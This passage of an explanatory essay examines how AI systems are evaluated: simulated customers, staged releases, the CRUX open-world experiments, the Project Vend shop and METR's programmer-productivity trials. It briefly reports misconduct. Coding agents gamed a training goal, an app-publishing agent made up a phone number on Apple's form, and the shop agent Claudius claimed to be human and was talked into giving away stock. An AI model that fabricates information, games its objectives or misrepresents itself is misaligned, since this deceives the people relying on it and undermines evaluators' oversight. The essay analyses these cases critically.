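Other companies combine simulation with tests on customers. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues tested customer-service agents at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, on synthetic customers played by language models. Some of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes the simulator. Among four versions of a card-delivery agent that Nubank had already used, the simulation correctly identified the best and worst but swapped the middle two. The synthetic customers were far too talkative, with 14.9% writing at least 200 words in a conversation, compared with 0.1% of real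 customers.

Even so, the simulation was useful for screening. Nubank tried 29 configurations of freely downloadable models in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. At first, the model it selected failed 35.2% of the checks on retrieving information, against 2.4% for the model already in use, so engineers revised its instructions before any customer used it. Nubank then compared the revised version with the existing one in an A/B test, a controlled trial with real customers. The share of cases that customers completed without asking for a person was 8.8 percentage points higher with the new version, and satisfaction did not clearly change. The test supports the decision to switch, but it doesn't show that the simulation identified the best configuration, because Nubank never tested the rejected ones with customers.

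Unlike a replay, a live comparison can establish an effect claim, because real people react to the answers and either get their problem solved or give up. Both versions also serve customers during the same weeks, so the weekly changes that complicated OpenAI's before-and-after comparison affect both. However, one group of customers gets the worse version. A bank can accept that when the likely harm is an annoying conversation about a lost card, but it would be much harder to justify if the new version might empty someone's account.

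A developer can use a staged release to limit who is exposed. Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its abilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The company planned to use what it learnt when releasing later models. Its own staff were also using the model heavily for coding, and Anthropic reports seeing it take misaligned actions to complete tasks. A staged release can reveal problems that arise when a model uses real tools or works on long projects, which a replay of single chat replies would miss. But security specialists at chosen companies don't use a model as the public does, and they are unlikely to try the scams that a criminal would. The company and its partners bear most of the risk, along with anyone whose systems the model can reach.

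Monitoring after release has the widest coverage, because it includes users and habits that nobody planned for, but by then everyone is exposed. It also has no control group, so a rise in complaints might come from the model or from a change in who is using it. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for customer-service agents in which monitoring is the last of several checks. A new version first goes through a fixed simulation test and an inspection of the resulting conversations. It then runs alongside the current version on live traffic. Finally, round-the-clock inspection of real conversations supplies confirmed failures for the next round of repairs.

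A numerical forecast makes these later checks more useful because observers know what would count as a surprise. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking implied 0.17 cases in the first 10,000 replies, while the actual rate implied three or four. If the forecast had been right, the chance of seeing three or more would have been below 1 in 1,000, so a release to a few thousand people could have exposed the error before the model reached everyone else.

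## What does one long task in the real world show?

An agent that spends ten days on one job gives evaluators a single outcome, whereas a live chatbot gives its developer thousands of replies to check a forecast against. To learn more from the agent's job, evaluators have to read what it did along the way. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave this kind of test its name in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They also introduced CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a group of researchers from universities, government, non-profits and industry who plan to run such tests regularly.

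### What makes an evaluation open-world

Kapoor and colleagues use five dimensions to distinguish open-world evaluations from benchmarks: whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms; whether the job would take a person days or weeks, in steps that depend on one another; whether there are only a few tasks; whether people may step in when something incidental blocks the agent; and whether the verdict comes mainly from reading logs rather than from an average score.

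No single dimension determines whether an evaluation is open-world or an ordinary benchmark. With the same tasks, GDPval resembles an open-world evaluation when experts grade the work by hand and an ordinary benchmark when a language model grades it.

Evaluators allow human help because they want to know the most an agent can do, given enough money and support. A capability that works today only under good conditions may soon be cheap and common, and an early demonstration gives people time to prepare. If an agent in an open-world evaluation meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, someone can solve it and let the agent carry on. That would be impractical across the hundreds of tasks in a benchmark, so there the agent may fail the task.

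Human help makes it harder to tell what an agent achieved by itself. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and his collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when working alone and produced solutions that gamed the goal, but one of them, Claude Code, succeeded when a person guided it. Anyone who heard only about the success would overestimate what the agent could do alone, so Kapoor and colleagues ask evaluators to record when, why and how people stepped in.

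They also ask evaluators to treat the logs as a main result, because a yes or no at the end of a ten-day job contains very little information. The log records how the agent divided up the work, where it got stuck and whether it misreported its progress. But a log can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so even careful readers with automated help will miss things.

### Publishing an app

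In CRUX's first experiment, an agent had to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Plenty of benchmarks already test coding, so the team asked for a simple app and focused on the bureaucracy of publishing it, including security certificates, a public privacy policy, compliance questionnaires and Apple's review. The run would succeed if the app appeared in the store. The team would also count how often the agent received help it could have managed without.

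The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, software that lets a model operate a computer for long periods. It had a virtual Mac and its own GitHub, Gmail and Apple developer accounts. Setting this up took about eight hours of staff time and $50. The team then did two dry runs, stopping before submission, and fixed the faults they found. They told the agent that it was in an evaluation and that they would count unnecessary requests for help. It could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs.

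In the main run, the agent took 45 minutes to write an app for breathing exercises, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. It then checked for a decision every five minutes until Apple approved the app ten days later.

Building and submitting the app cost about $25, and waiting for the review cost about $975. At the initial rate of $35 an hour, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400. Partway through, the agent started, unprompted, to delegate the checks to subagents (helper agents it launches for smaller jobs) and to keep shorter notes, which cut the rate to $3 an hour. The team had also set the checks to run six times as often as OpenClaw does by default. The $1,000 total therefore reflects how the checks were run more than the difficulty of publishing an app.

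People stepped in five times. In the essay version of the paper, Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these interventions to Apple's rules or to their own set-up. A person had to log in to the developer account and approve two-factor authentication, because Apple blocks simulated clicks on such dialogs. Someone also had to restart OpenClaw after it crashed once, and Apple's policy required the team to approve the app's release.

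The fifth intervention was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it could not find credentials the team had already given it. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent found a stored access key that let it resume monitoring without logging in.

Which interventions count as avoidable is partly a matter of judgement, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge in discussing the crash. They left it out because it was unrelated to the model's ability, but someone using OpenClaw for this job would still have had to restart it.

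The logs also showed a mistake that nobody had noticed during the run. Apple's form had a field for a phone number, and the agent made one up instead of asking the team. Kapoor and colleagues suspect it did so partly because they had told it they were counting its requests for help. Announcing the test may therefore have changed how the agent behaved, though it did not weaken the evidence of what the agent could do.

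Apple approved the app despite the false number. It also missed or accepted a sound switch that did nothing and a store screenshot with formatting errors. The app met the team's criterion for success, but that criterion was a coarse measure of quality. Because Apple's reviewers raised no objections, the experiment didn't test whether the agent could deal with a rejection.

Kapoor and colleagues warned, based on the result, that app stores should prepare for spam, and they told Apple four weeks before publishing. The warning requires only that an agent can sometimes publish an app, because a spammer can tolerate many failures. If one submission in ten got through, at $25 each, a published app would cost about $250 plus the cost of checking on the submissions. A company that wanted an agent to publish its one important app would care much more about the nine failures.

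### How much one success proves

If an agent succeeds in its only attempt at a task, the exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Such an interval excludes any success rate that would make a result at least this good, or at least this bad, less than 2.5% likely. The chance of success in a single attempt is the success rate itself, so one success excludes only rates below 2.5%.

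When all of n attempts succeed, the probability of that result is pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.025 gives the lower end of the interval:

lowest compatible success rate = 0.025^(1/n)

| Attempts, all successful | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 100 | 96% |

Even ten successes out of ten would be consistent with an agent that fails nearly a third of the time. The calculation also assumes independent attempts at the same task under the same conditions, so a hundred successful breathing apps would be little evidence that the agent could build a banking app.

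One success can still be strong evidence against somebody who thought the agent couldn't do the task. If one forecaster had given the agent an 80% chance of publishing the app and another had given it 1%, the success would favour the first by 80 to 1. If the second had said 40%, it would favour the first by only 2 to 1. A single demonstration can therefore do much to settle whether agents can do something at all, but it does little to settle a disagreement about how often they succeed.

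### A shop that kept changing

A longer test can have more than one outcome. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, managed the stock and set the prices. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

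Claudius lost money. In a later post, Anthropic recounts that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. The loss-making sales happened because customers were free to haggle and make mischief. A scripted test of shopkeeping could include a customer who asks for a discount, but it would include tungsten cubes only if its author had thought of them.

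For the next phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models, opened more locations and gave Claudius an AI boss called Seymour Cash. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Anthropic reported that the store made a profit each week. Because the models and the organisation changed together, nobody can tell from these results how much of the improvement came from better models.

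The profit also depended on who was shopping. Staff at the *Wall Street Journal*, whom the organisers had invited to attack the system, manipulated Claudius into giving its products away. The weekly profits show that the agent could make money from the office's customers, and the giveaway shows that determined people could still ruin its business. Neither result shows how often an ordinary shop would meet such people.

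Andon Labs has since given another Claude-based agent, Luna, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and the job of choosing the products, hiring human employees and making a profit. This shop is open to the public. The experiment will produce far more decisions than the app experiment did, but they will all come from one shop, where an early mistake such as a bad hire could affect months of results.

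### A compiler that divided opinion

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used a team of Claude agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates code people write into instructions a processor can run. The agents wrote it from scratch in two weeks, for about $20,000. This project was further from ordinary use because the agents worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Kapoor and colleagues still count it as open-world because it was one long task with human involvement and a qualitative assessment.

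The compiler passed 99% of a test suite for GCC, a widely used compiler, and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Admirers saw months of expert engineering done in days. Critics compared it with what a competent compiler engineer would make. It was less efficient than GCC even with GCC's optimisations switched off, and once the project reached about 100,000 lines of code, fixing one bug tended to break something else. An early complaint on its GitHub page was that it failed to compile "hello world", the program that beginners write first.

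Both sides could accept these facts, but they disagreed about what the compiler was supposed to demonstrate. Kapoor and colleagues blame this partly on the project's failure to state its aim clearly. The compiler is strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified job, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software people would want to rely on. If Carlini had announced beforehand whether success meant compiling the Linux kernel or producing a compiler that a stranger could install and use, readers would at least have known which result to argue about.

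A compiler is also an unusually favourable task for an agent, because the agent can run existing tests after every change to check that the code still works. Existing tests also helped a Cloudflare engineer who used Claude to rebuild the web framework Next.js for about $1,100. He reported covering 94% of the original, but critics later found security problems and pointed out how much the project relied on test suites and software that people had already written.

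### Research without an answer key

An agent cannot check whether its research is good by running a test suite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had some of the papers' own authors grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not find the answers online.

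One question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its internal weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects, without the correct answers, when a model that analyses tables of data becomes less accurate on new data. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and powerful graphics processors for its experiments. It again worked in OpenClaw.

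The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The human authors gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They found the agents' starting hypotheses sensible and a few minor results interesting, but the experiments badly chosen and the writing hard to follow. One reviewer objected that the agent had concluded that no signal could work after a few had failed.

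Two failures in two attempts are compatible with any success rate up to 84%, by the same calculation used for the app. The logs are more informative than the count. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on the alarm rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one, though it had about 110 hours left. The agents' own automated reviewer rejected every draft, often for reasons the human authors later gave, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, so a bigger budget alone would probably not have made the papers succeed.

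Kirgis and colleagues also gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex instead of OpenClaw. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes, though it found and used data with real rather than artificial changes. The repeated mistakes make it less likely that OpenClaw caused the original failures.

The result is limited to the agents of mid-2026. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. The instructions also required a paper and did not let the agents report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards writing up negative results. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly or became stuck on their early conclusions. The explanation matters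 for forecasting how soon a better model will fix the problem.

### Can anyone check the result?

Hardly anyone can afford to repeat these experiments, which is their most obvious weakness. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of agents doing AI research and development, reports three runs by each of seven models on each of 36 shorter tasks, or 756 runs, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. That many runs would cost $756,000 at the app's price of $1,000 a run, and about $15 million at the compiler's price.

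Kapoor and colleagues publish logs so that outsiders can at least check what happened in their single run. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) present a tool for such checks, which labels an agent's activities and links each label to its source in the log. They tried it on a CRUX run about the alarm question, in which the agents generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work that the main agent had delegated. Most of the activity was operational work and writing, with little sign that the agents spent a sustained period developing hypotheses. This fits the account by Kirgis and colleagues, although language models assigned the labels and could have made mistakes.

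However, three of the four people who did this check had also worked on the original study, so it was not independent. Kirgis and colleagues had withheld the detailed logs for this question because the human paper was not yet public, so an outsider could not have done the same analysis when the study appeared.

Some details in the second reading are also hard to reconcile with the first. Pilditch and colleagues counted 57 messages from the human operator, while Kirgis and colleagues describe three interventions. Both counts could be right, since one intervention could involve many messages and some messages may not be interventions, but a reader who knew only the smaller number might think the operator was much less active that week. Pilditch and colleagues also identify the model as Opus 4.7, while Kirgis and colleagues identify it as Opus 4.8, so either one of the papers contains an error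 or they examined different runs.

Published logs can't show how many other attempts there were. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of completing some impressive task, and 20 teams each let it try once. The chance that at least one team succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one team succeeds and publishes but the other 19 don't, readers will see a real success but greatly overestimate how likely it was. Since CRUX's dry runs for the app stopped before submission, the published run was not the best of several complete attempts. For many other demonstrations, readers can't tell whether the published run was chosen from several. Announcing each attempt in advance would help, as preregistration does for forecasts.

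Dry runs prevent an agent from failing because of a broken set-up, but each round of fixes also adapts the set-up to the task, so the final run may go better than a new user's first attempt. Dry runs also miss some problems. During the research study, a conflict between OpenClaw and Anthropic's models forced 14 restarts of the agent working on the alarm question and five of the other agent, and each restart erased part of the agent's working memory. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, because the agent with fewer restarts failed in the same ways.

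Experimenters also often have a stake in the result. Anthropic makes the model that ran the shop and wrote the compiler. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) had doubted that automating AI research would soon lead to runaway progress, and their study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, found agents failing at AI research. They acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate about self-improving AI and that this could influence their research. The reviewers who rejected the agents' papers co-wrote the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way.

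Blind review by strangers would remove some of these biases, but it is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. Kirgis and colleagues instead asked twelve collaborators for predictions before sharing any results. The median prediction was that the agents had a 30% chance of a weak accept or better. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about technical errors expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but they did not. For future studies, Kapoor and Narayanan want the core team to include people who disagree with them.

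An agent with internet access may complete a task by working out how to do it or by finding someone else's solution online. Next year's agent will be able to find more solutions, possibly including the logs that CRUX published, so its success on the same task would not clearly show that models had improved. Shadow evaluations avoid this problem by using questions from unpublished papers, but only until those papers come out. Testing later models therefore requires new papers and authors willing to spend days on reviews. CRUX planned to publish an experiment every one to two months, but none appears to have followed the research study. Kirgis and colleagues say they will repeat that study with more papers and newer models.

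## Do AI tools speed up experienced programmers?

Most programmers use AI to help with their own work, such as drafting a function or finding a bug, and few leave an agent to work alone for ten days. Companies buy the tools because they expect them to save time, and by early 2025 there was evidence that they did. Two experiments had found that programmers finished coding exercises 21% and 56% faster with AI, and field studies had found increases of 14% to 51% in measures of output such as lines of code.

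Sceptics could object to both kinds of study. In the experiment with the 56% gain, programmers built a very basic web server, which is unlike most paid work and probably resembles a lot of the code that models learn from. The field studies counted things that AI can inflate, because a model may write wordier code and a programmer may split one change into three.

METR designed a trial to avoid both problems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured how long developers spent on real tasks. The developers chose the tasks before learning whether they could use AI for them.

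### What people expected and what happened

The researchers gave 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts a detailed description of the trial and asked them to predict its result, paying up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. The 16 developers in the trial made their own forecasts for each task and estimated at the end how much AI had helped.

| Source of the figure | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
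|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, having contributed to them for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

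METR paid $150 an hour. The developers recorded their screens and reported their time on each task, including any changes that a reviewer asked for. They finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The effect of AI is the percentage change in average time:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

In the raw figures, tasks took 34% longer when AI was allowed. By chance, however, those tasks were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates of how long they would take without AI. A regression that adjusts for those estimates reduces the increase to 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

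That interval nearly reaches zero, so the evidence that AI slowed these developers down is only moderate. The evidence that the developers and experts were too optimistic is much stronger, because even the favourable end of the interval is 26 points worse than the developers' forecast and about 40 points worse than the experts'. In a later post, METR says it considered leading with the overestimate, which it thought more likely to hold in other settings. It kept the slowdown in the headline because it trusted the measurement and didn't want to choose which result the public heard based on its own views about AI.

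The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI would affect the time. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might explain why slower work could feel faster.

### How a capable tool can slow an expert down

At about the same time, METR published research showing that AI agents could complete software tasks that take people one or two hours. The tasks in the trial were about that long, and METR acknowledges some tension between the two results. As partial explanations, it suggests that the trial may understate what AI can do and that benchmarks and personal stories may overstate it.

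Becker and colleagues looked at 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and the models were unreliable enough that developers accepted fewer than 44% of their suggestions. The projects were large and complex, and they depended on knowledge that nobody had written down. The developers also knew the projects so well that AI had less to add. The last three reasons have as much to do with the setting as with the model, so a contractor who had just joined one of these projects might have saved time with the same tool.

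The same AI tool can slow down an expert and save a newcomer time, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to explain a task to the AI, wait and check the answer, and the answer is usable 40% of the time. Otherwise the developer does the task by hand. An expert who needs 60 minutes by hand will take an average of 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 66 minutes with AI, which is 10% longer. A newcomer who needs 120 minutes by hand will take an average of 30 + 0.6 × 120 = 102 minutes, a saving of 15%. This assumes that the newcomer checks the answer as quickly as the expert, which probably overstates the saving. The model would score 40% on a benchmark in both cases.

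Better prompting or more attempts by the model might also have raised the success rate. Becker and colleagues found no clear sign that developers improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but they might still improve with longer use. An agent that does much of a task may still save the developer no time if they have to add the missing tests and documentation.

METR's claim about tasks of one or two hours covered only software tasks that a program can score. Many readers took it as a claim about all tasks, and METR later wished it had stated the limit more clearly. The trial gives a specific reason to distrust personal stories, since 16 people who had just done the work misjudged its speed by roughly 40 percentage points.

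The trial's obvious faults don't seem to explain the result. Becker and colleagues found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings, and other ways of measuring time gave similar slowdowns. But 16 developers are too few to show reliably which kinds of people or tasks the slowdown affects. Becker and colleagues also warned that future models might speed up developers even in this setting.

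### A second trial that developers avoided

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 to test whether newer tools had changed the result. Six months later, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported that the trial's data were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

The trial included 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who returned from the first trial, METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction is 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

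Still, something probably changed for the returning developers. If the estimates of +19% and −18% were independent, chance would produce a difference this large only about 2% of the time (a rough calculation from the two intervals). However, only ten of the original 16 came back, and they brought different tasks. The figure for the new developers doesn't quite fit METR's account of the first trial. Their projects included smaller and newer ones, where AI should help more, yet their estimated gain was smaller. The intervals are wide enough for this to be chance.

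The larger problem is that developers kept some tasks out of the trial. In surveys, 30% to 50% of them told METR they did this because they did not want to do those tasks without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Some developers refused to take part at all, and METR's cut in pay to $50 an hour probably made refusals more common.

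To see what this does to an estimate, suppose that AI saves 50% of the time on two fifths of a developer's tasks and 5% on the rest, and that all the tasks would take equally long by hand. The true average saving is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%. Now suppose the developer withholds three quarters of the tasks in the first group. The trial receives only a quarter of them, or 10% of all her tasks, along with the 60% on which AI hardly helps. The measured saving is:

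(0.1 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%) ÷ 0.7 = 11%

The coin flip works here, and the trial correctly measures the saving on the tasks it receives. But that figure is half the true saving across all tasks, and adding more developers who behaved the same way would make it more precise without correcting it. The real bias could be larger or smaller, because METR knows what share of developers withheld tasks but not what share of tasks they withheld. METR thinks only a minority of tasks and developers were missing, which would limit the error.

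Some developers were also less likely to finish a submitted task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest without AI, the remaining ones would make work without AI look faster than it is. Developers who worked on a second task while an agent worked on the first found it hard to report how long either had taken.

METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and that developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. A sceptic could reply that developers withheld tasks on which they *expected* AI to help, and that the first trial had shown such expectations to be unreliable.

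TFD (2026) partly tested that objection in an independent reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The reanalysis estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample, with 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the others. Developers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, even if they overestimated how much. This evidence is weak, because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and preferred one that gave a large difference. A deliberately generous adjustment for the missing tasks and people raised the overall saving to about 20%, but no adjustment can replace the missing data.

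### Why time per task is not output

Even a perfect measurement of time per task would not show how much more a developer gets done with AI, because people change what they work on when some tasks become faster. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster someone with AI could do the work they did before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their current work would take without AI. Uplift in value is how much more their work is worth now that they have changed what they work on.

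METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but does not help with documents, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests. Her old list of work would take 6 hours with AI and took 8 without it, an uplift of 33% (8 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.33). Her new list takes 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 50% (12 ÷ 8 = 1.5).

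The uplift in value is usually between these, depending on how well extra pull requests can replace documents. METR illustrates this with the formula value = √(documents × pull requests), which gives a balanced mix a higher value than the same total made up mostly of one or the other. Her day was worth √(4 × 4) = 4 before AI and is now worth √(4 × 8) = 5.7, or 41% more. The second column of the table is for an engineer whose pull requests took five hours before AI and take one hour with it.

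| Measure of uplift | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| On old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| In value | 41% | 124% |
| On new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The more AI speeds up one kind of work, the more the three measures differ. Two people could watch the second engineer for a day, report uplifts of 67% and 200%, and both be correct. METR's ordering of the measures also assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and plan their day accordingly. The first trial makes that assumption doubtful, and METR notes that the order could reverse if people choose badly.

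METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick. For instance, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard for her data. Building it by hand would have taken her a week, but she would never have spent a week on it, so counting the week as time saved overstates what she gained.

Epoch AI studied the public code of OpenAI's Codex and had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. Even if the estimates are accurate, this result is hard to interpret because it measures the speedup on tasks people chose with AI available, and some of those changes may have been worth making only because AI made them quick.

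METR makes a similar criticism of Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that using Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for tasks making up 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%, a fivefold speed-up. A standard formula gives 0.11 × ln 5, or roughly 17%. But the 80% comes from requests that people chose to bring to Claude. A translator may work five times as fast on the paragraphs she pastes in and barely any faster on a contract she has to get exactly right, but the calculation applies the fivefold figure to both.

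The developers in METR's trials chose their tasks without knowing whether they would have AI, so the mix of tasks probably fell somewhere between what they did before AI and what they do with it.

### Asking programmers how much they gain

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three differently worded questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

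These multiples are larger than they may look next to the trials' percentages. Working three times as fast means spending 67% less time on a task, while the 18% reduction in time for METR's returning developers means working 1.2 times as fast. The survey is more recent than the trial and covers different people, including academics and founders, so their results could differ even if no one exaggerated.

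Several signs suggest that the reported gains were exaggerated, though. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains in value of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have known that such impressions are unreliable, or they may have given METR's earlier results too much weight.

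Respondents also recalled that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The first trial was under way then, and its participants were working more slowly with AI while believing it sped them up. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may well have been keener on AI than those who didn't.

The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. This is consistent with a large benefit, but an employee might also pay to make work less tedious, and nobody actually had to pay.

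METR knows of only one study, its own first trial, that compared what people believed about an outcome with what an experiment measured for the same people. There is good reason to discount self-reports about AI, but nobody knows how much to discount them for tools released since that trial.

### From code to released software

Companies can count what their programmers produce instead of asking anyone. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

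The company reached its target in the tenth month. Developers active in a given month averaged 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But other things at the company had changed too, so He and colleagues also compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among other developers there whose use of AI had stayed the same. For example, if an adopter goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those other developers go from 20 to 24, AI is estimated to have multiplied the adopter's output by 1.5 ÷ 1.2, or 1.25.

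Their main estimate by this method is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the gain built up with continued use. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so part of the estimated gain could reflect busy developers using more AI. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains since adoption of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

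Programmers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target for pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The result also fits METR's first trial better when repositories are separated by age. AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, while the estimated increase in older ones was 12%, which could be due to chance. The developers in METR's trial worked on projects that were ten years old on average.

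The company's extra output came with higher spending on Claude Code, which rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment.

If fewer people review the code, a pull request merged in 2026 may not have met the same standard as one merged in 2024. This matters because METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed a benchmark's tests. He and his colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but code that is merely hard to maintain could take years to cause trouble. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable for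 AI, with no limits on developers' use, so the researchers consider its gains closer to an upper bound than an average.

Developers can open more pull requests without releasing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers through the stages between writing code and releasing it. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

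| Measure of activity | Level after adopting AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

An enthusiast can report that AI raises coding activity by 180%, and a sceptic can cite a figure of 30% from the same study. Demirer and colleagues think the gain shrinks because people still do much of the later work, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Suppose coding takes 40% of the effort behind a release and people do the rest as before. Even if AI cut the coding time to nothing, the team could release only 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, times as much.

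Comparing the 180% increase in commits with the 30% increase in releases is slightly unfair to AI. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, since these agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, commits rise by about 140%, which is still far more than 30%. Counting releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains, so a team that releases on the first of every month will show no gain even if each release contains twice as many improvements.

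Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall from mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

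### The tools of late 2026

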